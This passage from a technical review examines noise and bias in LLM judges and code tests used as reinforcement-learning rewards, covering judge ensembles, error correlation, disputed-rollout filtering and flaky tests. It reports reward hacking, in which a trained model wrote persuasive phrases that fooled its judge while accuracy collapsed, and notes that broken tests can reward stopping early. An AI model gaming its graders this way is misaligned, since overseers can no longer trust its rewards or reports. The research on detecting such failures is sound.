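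*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) varied the number of calls more widely. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored each criterion from 0 to 100 at temperature 1.3, and the reward used the mean of 3, 5, 10 or 25 scores. The researchers then trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers rather than from GRPO's groups.

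| Scores averaged | Grading time on eight H100 GPUs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32 hours |
| 5 | 40 hours |
| 10 | 72 hours |
| 25 | 92 hours |

On two instruction-following benchmarks, the number of scores averaged made little difference. On a third, FollowBench, averaging fewer than 25 gave less consistent gains, with clear losses on constraints about content and situation. The paper suggests that noisy scores are usually good enough but that difficult, ambiguous constraints need steadier ones, which fits the arithmetic of borderline outputs. The experiment had no single-call run, so it doesn't show how much averaging three calls improves on using one. Averaging 25 scores took only 2.9 times as long as averaging three, probably because the server generated all the scores for a criterion from one request.

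### Precision about the wrong score

Averaging does nothing about bias. The expected squared error of a mean of k calls is

squared error = bias² + σ²/k

If a judge has a bias of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.14, the typical error is 0.17 for one call, 0.12 for the average of four and 0.11 for the average of sixteen, and more calls cannot reduce it below the bias of 0.10.

In the essay-scoring audit *LLM Judges as Raters*, nine of the 12 judges needed only one call to reach a reliability of at least 0.80, and the other three needed two. Yet the judges' average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. According to the paper, repeated calls make a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias.

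GRPO would cancel a judge's general harshness, but not its preference for particular essays. In the audit, those preferences had a variance of 3,471 and repeat error had a variance of 1,877. Averaging three calls would lower the total from 5,348 to 4,097, and averaging unlimited calls would lower it to 3,471, a reduction of 35%. The audit measured each judge's preferences against the average of the whole panel, so some of the remaining variance may reflect good judgement that the other judges lacked. More calls to the same judge can't show how much. Finding out requires human labels or other judges whose errors are not too strongly correlated.

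## Combining different judges

Averaging repeated calls to one judge does not remove its preferences for particular outputs. An ensemble, which combines the verdicts of several different judges into one reward, can also reduce the errors these preferences cause, because other judges may not have the same preferences. It cannot reduce errors that all the judges share, and recent measurements show that judges have many errors in common.

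### How correlation limits an ensemble

A judge's error on an output has three parts: an error that other judges share, a consistent error of its own, and run-to-run error. Suppose the variances of these parts across outputs are 0.004, 0.003 and 0.003. The total variance of a judge's error, σ², is then 0.01. Two such judges share only the first part, so the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.004 / 0.01 = 0.4. σ² excludes a judge's general harshness because GRPO cancels it.

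The sum of k judges' errors has variance kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ², because each judge contributes σ² and each ordered pair of judges contributes a covariance of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance for their mean:

variance of the mean = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

With four judges, the error variance of the average score is 0.0055, compared with 0.0025 if their errors were uncorrelated. Adding more judges cannot bring it below ρσ², or 0.004. Averaging four calls to one judge would leave about 0.0078, because repeated calls reduce only the run-to-run part of the variance.

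Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give an equivalent formula and convert it into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The four judges in the example are worth about 1.8 independent ones.

The formula assumes all judges are equally accurate. If they are not, adding a judge can make the mean less accurate. When ρ is 0.4, a plain mean of two judges beats the better judge alone only if the worse judge's error variance is less than about 1.9 times the better judge's. When ρ is 0.56, the limit is about 1.6 times.

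A plain mean also gives more influence to the judge whose scores are more spread out. If one judge's scores within a group run from 0.2 to 0.9 and another's from 0.8 to 0.9, the first judge largely decides the ranking. Afrin and Shihab therefore convert all scores to a common scale before averaging them.

### How correlated judges' errors are

Interest in judge panels goes back to Verga and colleagues' *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which proposed replacing one large judge with several smaller, varied ones. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that Verga and colleagues' panel outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli adds that they compared the panel with the average individual judge, an easier test than comparing it with the best one.

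Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families. They labelled 3,000 language-inference items, most of which ask whether one sentence follows from another, and chose the better answer in each of 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared small open-weight judges with newer and much stronger ones. Both studies counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the reference label.

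| Judges | Task | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | Language inference, three sets | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Kohli: the same nine | RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models with two prompts each | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 |
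| Hossain and colleagues: the same three | Safety comparisons | 0.60 | 1.4 |

Adding more judges soon stops helping much. Five of Kohli's nine judges provided 90% of the full panel's effective number of independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three language-inference datasets and found that a panel of 32 models was worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes.

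Choosing judges from different companies doesn't prevent correlation between them. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's main test were all from different companies, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, while raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 left it unchanged.

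The errors of strong and weak judges overlap much less. In Hossain and colleagues' RewardBench test, the average error correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge was 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 93.3%, with an effective number of 1.4. A higher effective number is therefore a poor reason to add a judge that is often wrong.

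Kohli similarly found that on RewardBench, a majority vote of nine judges was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. If the judges had the same individual accuracy but made independent errors, the majority vote would have reached 99.5%. A panel still offers some protection against choosing a bad judge, because an operator needs labelled examples to know which judge is best.

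These correlations may not carry over to a GRPO group. The studies compared errors across different questions, some of which are hard for every judge. Errors on several answers to one question could be more or less correlated, so an operator should measure the correlation on saved groups.

### Training on two judges

Liu and colleagues' *Judging the Judges*, from October 2026, tests ensembles as training rewards. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same rubrics throughout, changing only the judges and how the grader combined them. The table gives scores on 3,931 English HealthBench prompts. The untrained model scored 0.257.

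| Judges supplying the reward | Method | All rollouts | Disputed rollouts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Single judge | 0.296 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Single judge | 0.338 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | Single judge | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain mean | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Plain mean | – | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Confidence weighting | 0.330 | 0.364 |

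Averaging Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings did worse than using DeepSeek's alone, probably because the two judges were not equally good. The model trained on Gemini's ratings scored far lower than the one trained on DeepSeek's, but averaging gave both judges equal weight. A mean of two ratings also retains half of each judge's error. Liu and colleagues add that when two judges strongly disagree, the average reflects neither judge's assessment. They did not measure the judges' errors against human labels, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

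**Confidence weighting** uses each judge's probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5. The grader computes the expected rating and the variance of the probabilities around it, then gives the judge a weight of

weight = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge gives the rating 4 a probability of 0.9 and the rating 5 a probability of 0.1. Its expected rating is 4.1, its variance is 0.09 and its weight is 0.92. A second judge gives the ratings 2 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each, so its expected rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The weighted mean is 3.71, compared with 3.55 for a plain mean of the expected ratings. The grader divides the weighted mean by 5 to get the reward.

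The weight measures how sure a judge is, not how often it is right. A judge that is confidently wrong keeps its full weight.

**Removing disputed rollouts** means excluding them from the update when the judges' ratings are too far apart. The grader divides the gap between the ratings by 4, the largest possible gap, and removes the rollout if the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold used for medicine is 0.30, which corresponds to a gap of 1.2 points. The grader replaces the removed rollout's reward with the mean reward of the remaining rollouts in the group, so its advantage is zero.

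The best result, 0.364, came from using both methods. It beat the best single judge by 0.025, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. GPT-4o mini was both a training judge and the benchmark's grader, which could have favoured models trained on its ratings. When Liu and colleagues regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, the ensemble still scored highest, at 0.355 to the best single judge's 0.332.

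Comparing 0.364 with the plain mean's 0.307 exaggerates the benefit of the method, because the two results come from different pairs of judges. With GPT-4o mini in place of Gemini, a plain mean with disputed rollouts removed scored only 0.295, lower than either judge alone, so removal did not reliably make a plain mean better than a single judge. Removal also had little effect by itself, raising the score from 0.339 to 0.342 when GPT-4o mini supplied the whole reward and DeepSeek only identified disputed rollouts.

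### How far to trust the result

The scores were very sensitive to the removal threshold. Liu and colleagues tried several thresholds with the plain mean of Gemini and DeepSeek, using shorter answers to a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

| Threshold | Rollouts removed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

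The paper interprets this as evidence of a best setting between removing too many rollouts and removing too few. But removing 2% of rollouts should give a score between the scores for removing none and removing 5%, and the actual score was much lower than both. Chance differences between training runs are a more plausible explanation. The confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between runs, so they would not reveal this problem.

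The pair with confidence weighting showed even larger swings. On half of the HealthBench prompts, it scored 0.331 without removal, 0.235 at a threshold of 0.25, and 0.365 at a threshold of 0.30. The researchers chose 0.30 on that half and got 0.362 on the other half. The similar scores show that the threshold didn't merely suit one set of prompts, but the result could still come from a lucky training run, because both halves tested the same trained model.

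The choice of weights also had a large effect. Replacing the weight with the probability of the judge's most likely rating lowered the score from 0.336 to 0.214 on the 1,000-prompt sample, below the untrained model's 0.266. In the example with two judges, this change would leave the combined rating at 3.71. Such a small change in reward seems unlikely to cause such a large loss, which is another reason to repeat the runs.

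Liu and colleagues also trained on science questions, with five seeds per setting. On half of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the ensemble averaged 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. The difference, less than one question out of 99, was not statistically significant. This time the best threshold was 0.40, which removed 24% of rollouts, so a threshold tuned on one subject may not suit another.

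The medical result is a good reason to try an ensemble, but it is not strong evidence that a given pair of judges will outperform the better of the two alone. The most useful follow-up would be to repeat the best single-judge and two-judge settings with several seeds each.

### When the dissenting judge is right

Liu and colleagues warn that removing disputed rollouts could discard cases where one judge correctly detects a safety problem that the other misses. In one of their examples, the rubric required an answer to name the hormone motilin and mention the migrating motor complex, a pattern of contractions in the gut. The answer mentioned motilin but not the complex. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.00 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 2.63. The gap of 1.37 points exceeds the 1.2-point limit, so the filter would remove the answer. Training would then not discourage the omission, even though DeepSeek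 had detected it.

Such cases may be common. In the four training runs where GPT-4o mini was almost always the more generous judge on removed rollouts, the filter removed a quarter of all rollouts. Many of these may have had flaws that only the stricter judge penalised. The examples come from a different version of DeepSeek than the headline result, so the pattern may differ for the headline result.

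Part of the problem is that the filter compares raw ratings. If one judge rates every rollout in a group 1.4 points lower than the other, the two agree on the ranking, but the filter treats every rollout as disputed. An operator could avoid this by subtracting each judge's group mean before comparing. The filter would then remove only rollouts whose relative merit the judges disagree on. This adjustment appears to be untested.

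For serious failures, such as dangerous medical advice, averaging and removal are both risky because they let a lenient judge cancel a correct objection. It is safer to send these disputes to a person or a stronger judge, or to let any single judge's objection lower the reward. The last option increases false alarms, so the operator should check how often each judge raises them.

### Errors that every judge shares

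A disagreement filter cannot remove an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge adds 0.2 to the score of any answer with a confident tone. Their scores are identical to those that perfect judges would give if confident answers really were 0.2 better. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error that varies between outputs. Detecting it requires outside evidence about quality, such as human labels or a known answer.

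Optimisation makes this worse because it favours outputs whose scores happen to be too high. Afrin and Shihab analyse the case of choosing the highest-scoring of K candidates. Under their assumptions, the chosen candidate's quality is expected to fall short of the best candidate's by at most 2√(2v ln K), where v is an upper bound on the error variance of the judges' mean score. Using four correlated judges to cut v from 0.01 to 0.0055 lowers this limit by only about a quarter.

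Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found that shared errors ruined a training run. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without showing the judge the correct answers. The reward was based on the judge's probability of replying "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. With one judge, accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

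They then averaged the rewards from four judges: the model in training and three other small models. The reward became noticeably smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the model in training had found patterns of reasoning that most judges accepted even when the answer was wrong. Stronger judges might have delayed the collapse, but the result shows that making a reward less noisy does not necessarily make it safer.

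Giving a single judge the correct answer in a small share of its prompts helped much more than adding the three extra judges. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer and declined only slightly when 1% did.

### Three wordings of one prompt

An operator can also build a panel from one model by varying the prompt. Scale AI, a company that evaluates and trains AI systems, describes such a panel in an undated post about testing chatbots. Its engineers found that results from the same test could change by 10–15% from one day to the next. They replaced the single judge with three, each given a slightly different wording of the same prompt, and combined the results. According to the company, this reduced the variance by at least 50%.

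The 50% reduction in variance doesn't show that rewording the prompt helped, because the post doesn't compare it with three calls using the same prompt. If those calls were independent, they would reduce the variance by 67%. The correlation formula predicts a 50% reduction for three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.25. That correlation might come from provider changes that affect all three prompts on the same day. The 50% figure also describes variation in test results, which are averages over many conversations, so an operator can't tell from it how much individual rewards would vary.

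Varying the wording makes the reward depend less on one template, but it can't remove a preference that the model has under every wording. Hossain and colleagues had each of their small models judge with two quite different prompts, one asking it to choose between answers directly and the other asking it to rate them first. On RewardBench, the errors of judges built on the same model were slightly less correlated than those of judges built on different models. On UltraFeedback, another set of answer pairs, the errors of same-model judges were more correlated, by 0.19. A second prompt may therefore help almost as much as a second model on one task and much less on another.

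### More calls, a second judge or a stronger one

| Option | What it reduces | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More calls to one judge | Run-to-run error | All of the judge's consistent errors | One extra call each time |
| A second judge | Run-to-run error and each judge's own consistent errors | Errors that both judges share | The second judge's price, plus tuning |
| A stronger single judge | Possibly all three parts | Its own errors and those it shares with other judges | Usually a higher price per call |

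In the example at the start of this section, two calls to one judge leave an error variance of 0.0085, while one call to each of two equally good judges leaves 0.0070. If all calls cost the same, using both judges is better. If a call to the second judge costs nine times as much, the same money would buy ten calls to the first judge and leave an error variance of 0.0073. This is almost as good and avoids the work of combining two judges. A stronger judge that costs as much as the pair is worth choosing if its error variance is below 0.0070.

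In Liu and colleagues' medical runs, judge calls for 6,400 rollouts cost $4.46 with the best ensemble, including $0.99 for GPT-4o mini. Adding DeepSeek made judging about 4.5 times as expensive. It also roughly doubled the median time to grade a batch, from 1.0 to 2.1 seconds, because the grader called the judges one after the other. Calling them at the same time would avoid most of that delay.

The larger GPT-4o cost $18.42 as a single judge, and the model trained on its ratings scored 0.335, slightly less than the one trained on GPT-4o mini's ratings. Price is thus a poor guide to a judge's strength. In *Reliability without Validity*, GPT-4o cost about 17 times as much per input token as GPT-4o mini but agreed slightly less with the reference labels on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.31 compared with 0.33. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b cost the same per input token as GPT-4o mini and had a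 kappa of 0.69.

Benchmark agreement is also not enough to choose a judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with gpt-oss-120b as judge scored lower on HealthBench than the one trained with GPT-4o mini (0.322 versus 0.339) and wrote much longer answers. A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still have a weakness that training exploits. Before a full run, the operator should train briefly with each candidate judge and compare the resulting models using human labels, or at least a judge that was not used in training.

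An operator can use saved rollouts to find which part of the error is largest. Repeated calls measure the run-to-run part, and measuring the rest requires human ratings of whole groups. After subtracting the group mean from every set of scores, the operator calculates each judge's error on each rollout and the covariance between the judges' errors. In Kohli's data, the effective number settled after about 200 labelled items, though grouped rollouts may require more because they share a prompt.

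Mistakes in the human ratings make judges' errors look more correlated than they are, because the same mistake affects every judge's measured error. Afrin and Shihab suggest getting two independent human ratings of each output and measuring one judge's errors against the first rating and the other judge's against the second, so that the raters' mistakes cancel on average.

If run-to-run variance is the largest part of the error, the simplest remedy is to call the existing judge more times. A second judge is worth paying for when the two have similar accuracy and mostly make different mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, the money is better spent on checks that don't rely on a judge, such as comparison with known answers, human review or, for code, running tests.

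## Comparing judge noise with the noise of tests that run code

For code, a grader can run tests instead of asking a judge. Some tests are flaky, meaning they can give different results on the same code, but on carefully filtered benchmarks this seems to happen less often than a judge changing its verdict. Tests that give the same wrong result on every run are a much more common problem than flaky tests.

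### Why the same code can pass and then fail

An execution-based grader tests the model's code in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. Many conditions can differ between runs.

| Cause | How it can change a result |
|---|---|
| Time limits | A test that normally takes 55 seconds exceeds a 60-second limit on a busy machine |
| Processor contention | A background task finishes later than the test expects |
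| Memory contention | The system kills a process that briefly exceeds its memory limit |
| Test order | One test leaves behind a file or setting that makes another test fail |
| Concurrency | Two threads change the same data in a different order |
| Network calls | An outside website is down, or a downloaded package has changed |
| Clocks | A stored value expires before the test reads it |
| Random seeds | A test happens to draw an unusual input |

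A test can be flaky on one machine and stable on another. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests that an earlier study had found to be flaky, using different hardware. Only 62 passed in some runs and failed in others, while 61 gave the same result in all 100 runs. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that a test's code often isn't enough to show whether the test is flaky. An operator should therefore look for flaky tests on the machines that will grade the training runs, under a similar load.

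Sometimes the model's own code causes the variation. If a solution has a bug that appears only when two threads run in a certain order, a test that fails half the time is detecting a real fault. Rerunning the tests on the task's reference solution helps identify the cause, because an intermittent failure there usually comes from the test or the environment.

### How often test results change

The most direct measurement comes from *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which regraded 1,929 saved patches (code changes). Versions of a self-improving coding agent had written the patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. The researchers graded each patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor. They later repeated all six gradings on a second machine, then tried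 rebuilt containers.

| What differed between gradings | Patches whose verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs with four processors) | 2 (0.1%) |
| A quarter of a processor instead of four | 2 (0.1%) |
| A second machine | 10 (0.5%) |
| Rebuilt containers | 16 (0.8%) |
| The original grading, from the agent's archive | 23 (1.2%) |

The first row counts patches with mixed results across the three runs, and the others compare majority verdicts. The first two rows count the same two patches.

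A test that gives the same result every time on one machine can give a different result on another. Seven of the 23 patches whose results differed from the archive were for one task in Django, a web framework. They passed in all 42 runs on the first machine and failed in all 42 on the second, where the logs showed database errors. Ding and colleagues could not find the cause. Nine other patches failed because their tests fetch a web page that the isolated containers couldn't reach, and the remaining seven differences followed a change to the list of required tests.

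These rates may be lower than in ordinary training data. Human reviewers had filtered the benchmark's tasks, and the patches came from only three projects. Django supplied 73% of the patches.

Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, a company post from July 2026, covers a wider range of training tasks. The company ran the tests on each task's reference solution and retried failures up to ten times. It dropped 56 of the 4,578 tasks in R2E-Gym (1.2%), mostly because their tests were sensitive to timing or the network. That figure includes broken tasks as well as flaky ones, so it is not a flake rate. Retrying can also hide flakiness. If one pass in ten attempts is enough, a task whose reference solution fails half the time will almost always be kept.

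Rare failures take many runs to find. A test that fails 0.1% of the time needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of failing at least once. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) used 10,000 runs and warns that even that many may miss some flaky tests.

### Variation between whole agent runs

Some widely cited figures for noise in coding benchmarks are much larger, but they come from whole agent runs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limits to 2.1% with three times the resources and 0.5% with no limits. The model scored 6 percentage points higher without limits than under the strictest ones.

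Most of that gain came from new approaches that the extra resources made possible, not from correcting false failures. Tripling the resources removed more than half of the infrastructure errors but did not significantly change the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the agent had enough memory to do things like install large software packages. In a similar test on SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

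An agent also writes different code each time it attempts a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. To measure how much of this variation comes from the grader, researchers have to regrade saved code, as Ding and colleagues did.

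Infrastructure failures still matter in training. If the system kills a rollout for using too much memory, the trainer may record a reward of 0 even though no test ran. The grader should log these cases separately from failed tests. Some setups can't run every task. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems.

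### Where each grader's errors fall

Flaky results seem to cluster in certain tasks. Both of Ding and colleagues' unstable patches were for the same task, out of 200. The 23 patches that differed from the archive came from four tasks, whereas random errors would have been spread across about 20. Most of the tasks that Prime Intellect removed from R2E-Gym involved two networking libraries, aiohttp and tornado.

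There is less evidence that flaky tests mainly fail correct code. It seems likely when every test must pass, because one spurious failure is enough to reject a correct solution, while a wrong solution is accepted by luck only if every test that should fail happens to pass.

Ding and colleagues' reruns of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, gave mixed results. In one set of tasks, two accepted patches and one reference solution each failed a single run because of the same intermittent crash. In another set, none of the 281 accepted patches that passed three baseline runs failed in six other runs, but one of 112 rejected patches passed once in nine runs. These counts are too small to establish whether accepted patches fail on a rerun more often than rejected patches pass.

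The claim that judges' flips cluster on borderline outputs is partly true by definition, but the repeated-grading studies described earlier found that a minority of outputs produced most of the flips. It is less clear whether these outputs cluster by task, as flaky tests do. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used only one pair of answers per question, so it can't show whether the question or the particular answers made a verdict unstable.

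An operator can find many flaky tasks before training by rerunning their reference solutions, and then repair or drop those tasks. Borderline outputs are harder to remove in advance because the model keeps producing new ones.

The harm also depends on how many rollouts an error affects. If an outside website is down while the grader tests a whole group, every rollout may get 0, and GRPO makes no update. An intermittent crash that affects only one correct rollout gives it a large negative advantage. This fits Plesner and colleagues' finding that errors shared by a whole group do less damage than independent ones.

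### A worked comparison

Suppose a correct solution has to pass 50 tests, each of which fails spuriously 0.1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all 50 tests pass with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or 0.951. The grader therefore rejects the correct solution in 4.9% of runs.

Suppose a judge grades a correct solution on ten equally weighted criteria, and each verdict independently flips from pass to fail 1% of the time. At least one verdict flips in 9.6% of gradings (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but each flip lowers the reward by only 0.1.

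| | 50 tests, all must pass | Ten criteria, share passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradings with a changed reward | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Effect of one error | 1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 0.22 | 0.03 |

Most of this difference comes from the scoring rule. If the judge's reward were 1 only when all ten criteria passed, its standard deviation would be 0.29. If the reward for tests were the share that passed, its standard deviation would be 0.004.

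A smaller run-to-run standard deviation doesn't necessarily give a better training signal. Suppose half the rollouts in a group are correct and the tests always reject the wrong ones. The tests then have a within-group reliability of about 0.91, because the gap between correct and incorrect solutions is large. The rubric has the same reliability if the quality it measures has a standard deviation of 0.1 within the group. Across the group, the tests' noise is about five times larger than the rubric's, but the real differences in their rewards are also about five times larger.

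A group of eight correct rollouts has no real differences to learn from. At least one rollout fails the tests spuriously in 33% of such groups, and at least one loses a rubric criterion to judge noise in 55%. If exactly one rollout loses reward, its advantage is −2.65 in either case, even though a rubric flip changes the reward only slightly, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

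The example probably exaggerates the noise of a carefully filtered test suite. In Ding and colleagues' sample, 769 patches had originally passed. If each had a 4.9% chance of failing spuriously in each run, about 100 would have given mixed results over three runs, but only two of all 1,929 patches in the sample did.

Rerunning failed tests is an effective remedy. If the grader rejects a solution only after two failures, it rejects the correct solution in the example 0.24% of the time instead of 4.9%. Rerunning failed tests skews rewards less than rerunning a judge after it rejects a solution, because wrong code rarely passes a good test by luck. The exception is code with an intermittent bug, which is more likely to pass if the test is run again.

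### Tests that are wrong every time

A test can be repeatable and still reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't specify. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the description.

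OpenAI chose tasks on which its model often failed, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were sound, the 82 flawed tasks would be 16% of the 500. Ding and colleagues found that results varied across identical reruns on only one of 200 tasks. Consistently wrong tests are therefore a much bigger problem than flaky ones on this benchmark.

One of the flawed tasks asks for a change that lets a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A correct solution that uses another name fails with an import error every time.

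In a GRPO group, a rollout that happened to choose that name would get a positive advantage, and equally good solutions would get negative ones. If the task came up repeatedly, the model could learn to use the name without getting better at programming. The tests may also reward a model for remembering the original solution. On a Django task, GPT-5.2 correctly inferred an unstated requirement from its memory of the release notes.

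OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated review with a final check by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while engineers identified 249. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests would accept an incomplete solution. Training on such a task can reward the model for stopping early.

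SWE-bench also runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the original bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the available test files and found accepted patches that broke other parts of the software. It reran the failing tests 20 times on the reference solution to exclude flaky tests, so that their failures would not be counted as errors in the patches.

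The test environment can be consistently wrong too. For 11 selected tasks, Ding and colleagues built an offline store containing only the software packages that the reference solution needed. The reference solution passed every time, but 6 of 15 other accepted patches failed all three runs because they needed different package versions. All six passed once the researchers supplied those versions. Testing only the reference solution can therefore miss this problem, though the results don't show how common it is because the tasks were chosen deliberately.

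### How to compare the two graders fairly

A fair comparison uses the same outputs, the same number of reruns and the same reward scale for the judge and the tests. It also needs a separate judgement of whether each output is correct.

1. Save whole groups of rollouts for coding tasks, including both correct and incorrect solutions.
2. Grade each rollout at least ten times with the tests and ten times with the judge, following the measurement procedure described earlier. Use a fresh container for every test run.
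3. Put the rewards on the same scale. Compare "all tests passed" with "all criteria passed", then the share of tests passed with the weighted share of criteria passed.
4. Ask engineers to label each solution as correct or incorrect without showing them either grader's results.
5. Report each grader's within-output standard deviation, its reliability within groups, and how often it rejects correct solutions or accepts incorrect ones.

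The benchmark's own tests can't supply the correctness labels, because the tests would then be right by definition. Another judge is also a poor choice. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even when frontier models checked detailed criteria for coding agents' work.

Ten reruns can give a good estimate of the average flake rate over hundreds of rollouts, but they will miss many individual flaky tasks. A suite that rejects correct code 4.9% of the time has only a 39% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. Finding the flaky tasks therefore requires more reruns of the reference solutions.

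No published study appears to have made this comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues' *Agentic Rubrics* comes closest. The researchers graded the same patches with tests and with a rubric. About 89% of the time, a patch that passed the tests scored higher on the rubric than one that failed. But they repeated only the judge's verdicts and treated the test results as correct. When a patch passed the tests but scored poorly on the rubric, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful objections, but this was not an independent check because GPT-5 had also done the rubric grading.

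A rough comparison across studies suggests that test results change between runs much less often than judge verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than 20 criteria per task, and 2% of its criteria changed verdict over five gradings. If unstable criteria are spread randomly, about a third of patches would have at least one. Ding and colleagues found mixed test results for only 0.1% of patches. However, the studies used different patches, and a changed criterion usually moves the reward only slightly.

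### Graders that combine tests with a judge

Tests and judges can check different things. Some tasks in Raghavendra and colleagues' *SWE Atlas* ask an agent to reorganise code without changing what it does. A solution succeeds only if it passes the regression tests and meets every mandatory criterion, such as removing old definitions. Each model passed the tests on 60–80% of these tasks, but pass rates on the criteria were roughly 15 to 40 points lower, so the tests missed most of the unfinished work.

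Requiring both parts to pass combines their errors. With the error rates in the worked example, a correct solution passes all the tests with probability 0.951 and all ten criteria with probability 0.904. It passes both with probability 0.86, so the grader rejects it 14% of the time.

If the reward is instead a weighted average, with half from the all-or-nothing test result and half from the share of criteria passed, its standard deviation is about 0.11, and the tests account for 98% of the variance. Averaging more judge calls would barely reduce the noise, whereas rerunning failed tests would remove most of it.

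To find out why a reward changed, the operator needs a record of both parts from each grading:

- the result and log of every test, including timeouts and memory kills
- the exact container and machine
- every criterion's verdict, with the judge's prompt and raw reply

The operator can then recalculate the first reward with only the new test result, and again with only the new judge verdicts. Suppose the reward is the test result multiplied by the judge's rubric score. The first grading gives 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, and the second gives 0 × 0.8 = 0. Changing only the judge's score in the first grading gives 0.8, while changing only the test result gives 0. The tests therefore caused the drop to zero, although the judge's score also changed.

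When a grader combines tests with a judge, the operator can find out which part is unstable by rerunning the tests ten times with the judge's verdicts fixed, then regrading with the judge ten times with the test results fixed. This shows which part changed the reward, but not which result was right. If the judge reads the test log, the operator must give it the same saved log each time. Otherwise a flaky test can change the judge's verdict, and the operator may blame the wrong part of the grader.
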